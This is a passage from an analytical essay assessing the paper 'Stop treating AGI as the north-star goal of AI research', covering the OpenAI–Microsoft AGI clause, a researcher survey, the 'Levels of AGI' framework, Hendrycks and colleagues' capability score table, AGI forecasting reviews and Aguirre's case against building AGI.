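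The figure was based on what investors were owed, so it looks more like protection for them than a theory of intelligence. "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" says that the economic definition "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI", but offers no evidence for this. A clause about when a licence ends need not affect what engineers build. The clause is much stronger evidence of exclusion, because two companies negotiated a threshold for a technology they expected to affect everybody, and the public learned of it from a leak.

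They have since changed the terms twice. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would do so prematurely. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that these payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpret it as the end of the clause. Brockman said in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their interpretation.

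The two companies did roughly what the paper recommends to researchers when they replaced a disputed concept with a date and a sum of money. The agreement became more specific but not more inclusive, because the public had no more say over the new terms than over the $100 billion.

### Whether AGI is the field's goal

The paper's call for the AI research community to stop treating AGI as its north star assumes that the community does so now. The survey in which 77% of respondents preferred an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to the direct pursuit of AGI seems to contradict this. In a forum post about the results, van der Weij reports that 23% preferred direct pursuit.

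The survey is informative but limited. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Some 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, while 53% were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 77% would represent about 110 to 200 people.

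The question's wording matters more than the sample size, because someone could want AGI very much and still put an acceptable level of risk first. The 77% therefore can't all be counted as opponents of the goal.

Even so, the result makes the paper's title harder to defend. If most researchers do not put AGI first, the call to stop doing so does not apply to them. The criticism fits a few large laboratories much better, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have openly adopted AGI as a goal.

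The authors could answer that a few laboratories can steer a field without persuading it. AAAI notes that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where they can get hardware more easily than in academia. A student who thinks AGI is a silly goal may still use the laboratories' models, compete on their benchmarks and apply for jobs there. This is the most convincing reading of the paper, but it means that the people with the most power to follow its advice are executives and investors, not the researchers who attend ICML.

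### Pluralism and wider inclusion

The first recommendation was to state goals more specifically. The second is pluralism: the field should pursue many worthwhile goals by many approaches. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They cite research which found that varied groups and methods help solve problems and advance knowledge.

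Whether spreading resources helps depends on how much each approach gains from scale. Suppose a field can put all its computing power into one approach with a 60% chance of success, or split the power evenly between that approach and an unrelated one. If the split gives the first approach a 50% chance and the second 25%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%, which is slightly better. But if the first approach needs scale, and halving its power cuts its chance to 30%, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.75, or 47.5%. The laboratories are betting that their approach needs scale.

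Pluralism about goals is easier to defend than pluralism about approaches, and the paper mostly argues for them together. A single general-purpose model can help with mathematics, tax returns and legal advice, so a field could have many goals and still train only a few very large models. But any fault in a shared model will turn up in everything built on it. The paper does not say who would redistribute the computing power, most of which belongs to companies. It mentions that governments are beginning to give researchers access to large computers, but describes equal resources as an aspiration.

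Their third recommendation is to include more people in setting goals, such as users, experts from other fields, data annotators who label training examples, and anyone the results will affect. They argue that this leads to better ideas, and that people are owed a justification for technology that will change their lives. For instance, tenants might tell the developers of a tool for checking eviction notices that finding a lawyer is a bigger problem than finding defects in the notices.

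People who take part in setting research goals may not want what the paper recommends. Patients with an incurable disease might decide that a very capable general system is their best hope, and ask for more work on AGI. The paper's argument could accommodate AGI as one goal among many, but not easily as the main goal chosen by a fair and inclusive process. The paper does not discuss that case.

### Benefiting human beings as the fallback

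Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the overarching goal if the field insists on having one. By itself, this goal fails their own test of specificity. Almost every laboratory would claim to pursue it, and OpenAI's charter already says that its mission is to make sure AGI "benefits all of humanity". An employer and the clerk whose job a system replaces could both endorse the goal but disagree about whether the system meets it.

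The authors point out that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or consumers. A hospital can measure whether a tool shortens waiting times without first agreeing on a theory of human welfare. This is fair, but the measurable goal is then shorter waiting times, and the larger goal of human welfare is only a reason to care about them.

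Their more ambitious answer is that democratic procedures should settle what counts as a benefit. Everyone could question proposals, deliberate and dissent, and developers would be accountable to participants as rights holders. This process would define the goal, instead of researchers defining it in advance.

A defender of AGI could likewise say that the public should deliberate about what AGI means. The paper's goal still has an advantage, because people discussing "benefit" immediately face the question of who benefits, whereas they can discuss "intelligence" for a long time without asking it. But the paper does not describe an institution that could run such a deliberation for a technology used around the world, or say what researchers should do until one exists.

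The paper recommends pluralism, but its proposal also relies on consensus. In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that they do not reject unifying goals in principle, and that strong consensus may be crucial for collective action on problems such as climate change. They object to assuming from the start that AI research needs a unifying goal. Anyone who wants to keep AGI as the north star would therefore have to show that a shared goal would do AI research more good than harm, and that AGI is the right one.

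## The case for keeping AGI: better definitions, forecasts and warnings

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end their paper with the objection that AGI may be a good north star and that a better definition may let researchers avoid the traps. They call this a strong alternative view and cite several thoughtful attempts at such a definition.

Few others have joined the argument, and no safety writer or forecaster seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper. Yang and colleagues, who audited the 2025 position papers, offer a possible reason. They think argument alone rarely changes what a field works on, and that the papers that did change it usually gave other researchers something to build on or test, such as a benchmark. They picked their examples by hand, so this is only a suggestion, but it fits this paper, because researchers can ignore its recommendations without refuting them.

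The case for keeping the concept of AGI comes from people who define it, forecast it or warn about it. They were addressing similar questions but not replying to the paper.

### "Levels of AGI" and the authors' rebuttal

The paper's example of a better definition is "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework puts leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". Most earlier writers used "AGI" to mean what the framework calls "Competent AGI", a later level that no public system had reached. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that Morris and colleagues want tests that resemble real use, and that they treat AGI as a path instead of a single threshold.

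Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit the framework with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, which makes a false consensus less likely. Morris and colleagues also compare their levels to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. A society that adopted such a standard for AI could tie each level to specific risks, and people could see which values the standard favoured.

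"Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" still favors dropping the goal. One reason is that people often embrace AGI because they want a single vision to unify the field, which conflicts with pluralism however well someone defines the vision. Another is that "intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost anything, so interested parties can project utopias or disasters onto AGI to support their calls for power and resources. The authors think this hype will happen no matter how careful researchers are.

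The argument for pluralism works against making AGI the field's only aim. It is weaker against Morris and colleagues' framework, because a lab could rate its models on their scale while pursuing other goals. A level with stated tests is also already fairly specific, although "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" argues that a better-defined AGI would conflict with its call for specific goals.

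The point about hype is stronger, because no definition can fix hype. OpenAI's president called AGI fuzzy in September 2026, and news outlets still ran headlines saying it had arrived. But the word "intelligence" is also in the name of the whole field, so a researcher who promised advances in artificial intelligence instead of AGI would still have half of the problem. Adding "general" probably makes the hype worse, but "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" doesn't show by how much.

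_What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025), published a month after the paper, accepts that hype has reduced AGI to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever they like. But it still calls AGI a well-established and rigorous field of research, and defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A researcher in that field could reasonably object to giving up the term because executives misuse it.

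### Scoring models against an educated adult

The most detailed attempt at a better definition since the paper was published is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025). It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about its risks, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims people make for deep learning.

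Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists built it by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it, give each 10 points, and divide each into narrower abilities that they test with tasks adapted from human tests. General knowledge, for instance, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

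| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

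Both models scored zero for memory storage, so neither earned any credit for learning new things and retaining them. The scores stop at GPT-5, so they do not show where GPT-6.2 Astra would stand.

The equal weights are a value judgement of the kind the paper complains about, although Hendrycks and colleagues say openly that they chose them to prioritise breadth. The choice affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI. Without memory storage, its total would be 57 out of 90, or 63%. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would be 51%. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting would put GPT-4 ahead. People with different values can therefore agree that the models improved while disagreeing about how close they were to AGI.

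The total can also mislead. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% but could not remember what its user told it yesterday. An employer might prefer a model that scored 75% without such a large gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of what the paper calls bad science, because they say what they are measuring and make claims that can turn out to be wrong. Their definition has no fixed dataset, and anyone can assess a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but two assessors could give the same model different scores.

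The definition gives no reason to want a system that scores 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the lack of a reason matters mainly if somebody adopts the score as a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues present it more as a gauge of how far current systems are from human-level cognition.

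Better definitions have also not brought researchers closer to agreeing on one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares Morris and colleagues' levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' score and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. It then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, only the one based on task performance supports the claim. One person chose and scored the definitions, so someone else might get somewhat different results. Still, the findings are a problem for the view that AGI just needs a better definition. Having several fairly precise targets is an improvement, but researchers who want one north star would still have to choose among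 them.

### Another single goal in place of AGI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also argued that the field should stop using AGI as its north star. Their best-known co-author is Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. They do not cite Blili-Hamelin and colleagues but agree with them that AGI has no settled meaning and that AI research has become too uniform.

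But their main argument is that human intelligence is not general, so it makes no sense to call a machine general because it matches people. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they don't notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, seems brilliant only compared with other people, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him.

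Hassabis objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points seem right. The two sides mostly disagree about what "general" should mean, which illustrates the paper's complaint about that word.

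Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Morris and colleagues' definition as infeasible and the one in OpenAI's charter as impossible to assess. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because human cognition is not truly general. That last criticism is harsh, since Hendrycks and colleagues' ten tests would work equally well under a different name.

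Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Speed is easier to measure than intelligence, but somebody still has to decide which skills count. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but leave that term undefined and say its exact definition makes little difference to their argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably say that leaving the term undefined hides a value judgement.

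Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that SAI favours specialists. With limited resources, they say, a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will do worse at proteins than one that works only on proteins. The mathematical results that general-purpose models produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with this view. Goldfeder and colleagues do allow that a general model could win by sending different tasks to different internal parts, but they count this as specialisation, which makes it hard to think of a success by a general model that would be evidence against their view.

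These critics replaced AGI with another single goal centred on an undefined value. The wish for a unifying goal evidently does not depend on the word AGI. This supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' case for pluralism, but also suggests that dropping the word alone would achieve little.

### Forecasting AGI

Forecasters have a more practical reason to keep the concept: they need to name what they are predicting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasters' methods for RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

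The review found that estimates had moved earlier under several definitions.

| What people were forecasting | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (survey of AI researchers) | 2060, asked in 2022 | 2047, asked in 2023 |
| Full automation of labour (survey of AI researchers) | 2164, asked in 2022 | 2116, asked in 2023 |
| AGI (Metaculus, a forecasting platform) | about 2070, asked in 2020 | about 2033, asked in early 2026 |

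In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for the two targets were 69 years apart, so reporting only that "experts expect AGI" by a certain year leaves out most of the information. People can also disagree because they predict different stages. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, since a system can exist for years before it changes the economy.

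But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. This limits how much the Illusion of Consensus can explain, because forecasters who all used the same definition would still disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

Sarma and colleagues mix up two definitions in a review that warns against doing so. Their summary describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task. A later chapter describes it as systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard, and attributes that wording to the same survey. The paper's first trap therefore probably affects some specialists too.

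Both sides can cite the shift towards earlier forecast dates. Defenders of AGI can say that the dates for the various definitions moved together because the definitions have enough in common, so the concept refers to something real. Critics can answer that the useful information came from the separate questions, and that nobody needed a single word for all of them.

Specific questions also have a drawback. Metaculus has to write criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this tends to make the target easier than what most people mean by AGI, and the forecasts earlier as a result. People need a broader idea of AGI to notice what a checkable question leaves out. This seems a good reason to keep the vague concept alongside the specific ones, but not to make it the goal of a whole field.

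### Whether a jagged technology can have a threshold

Under "Foundational Objections", Sarma and colleagues consider whether forecasting AGI is a mistake altogether. The objection starts from jaggedness, the idea that a system can be strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. A model might write code like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. If abilities stay this uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the many quantities into one.

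They reply that AGI can still be a coherent threshold. If it means doing every task at the level of a human expert, then a jagged system has not reached it yet. This is correct, but a north star also has to guide people along the way. Sarma and colleagues concede that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. A laboratory with such a system could define AGI and still not know whether it was close to achieving it.

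Sarma and colleagues recommend continuing to forecast, saying explicitly what each forecast is about, and tracking several abilities instead of one threshold. This is close to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for specific goals, but Sarma and colleagues want to improve forecasts of AGI, not replace the concept.

The review also gives a good example of a shared target helping an industry. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Chip companies then used it as a common plan because each expected to fall behind if it missed the pace, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who want AGI to unify AI research could cite this example, but it supports having a shared goal much more than it supports choosing AGI as that goal, because engineers could count the components on a chip and everyone who followed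 Moore's Law agreed on what to count.

### AGI as a hazard

Some people use the term AGI to name something they do not want anyone to build. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025), he argues that humanity should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build something else.

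He accepts much of the criticism of the term. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* he says that AGI has never had a particularly good definition, that people differ too much for there to be one "human level", and that a machine could be far above people at some things and well below them at others. But he thinks people still need a way to discuss levels of ability that would seriously affect society, so he names several. "Human-competitive" systems do a broad range of tasks as well as a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" ones do most tasks as well as an expert. "Full" AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

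Someone can think AGI is a terrible goal and still need the word to say what the danger is, just as doctors need names for diseases they hope nobody will catch. "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" (2025) argues that the field should not aim for AGI. Aguirre agrees and goes much further. According to the website for his essay, Keep The Future Human, systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". It recommends "Tool AI", which helps people and remains under their control.

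The paper's argument about hype also applies to warnings, because it covers dystopian projections as well as utopian ones. A frightening account of AGI can make the companies building it look more important, and can help people who ask for money or authority to deal with it. But an accurate warning could have the same effects. Whether a particular warning is hype depends on how dangerous the technology is, which the paper does not try to settle.

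A hazard also needs a different kind of definition from a goal. Researchers pursuing a goal want to know when they have achieved it, whereas a regulator wants to act before harm happens and may set the threshold low. Aguirre's full AGI is a very high bar for regulation, because a system that wrote bad poetry would not qualify but might still be extremely dangerous. His lower grades of AGI, and his focus on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, look more useful for writing rules.

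The hazard may not need to be called AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology may arrive before AGI under any definition. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind respond to specific dangerous abilities instead of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that research on systems' behavior and risks goes on without the label.

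Aguirre worries most about abilities in combination, which lists of specific abilities could still miss. He imagines a criminal organisation using full AGI to hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once while keeping ahead of the police. People can already do each of these things separately, but the danger comes from one system doing all of them well, without help and at enormous scale. A regulator who checked the abilities one at a time might approve them all and miss this danger. So regulators probably need a term for systems that combine broad ability with autonomy, but it could be narrower than AGI.
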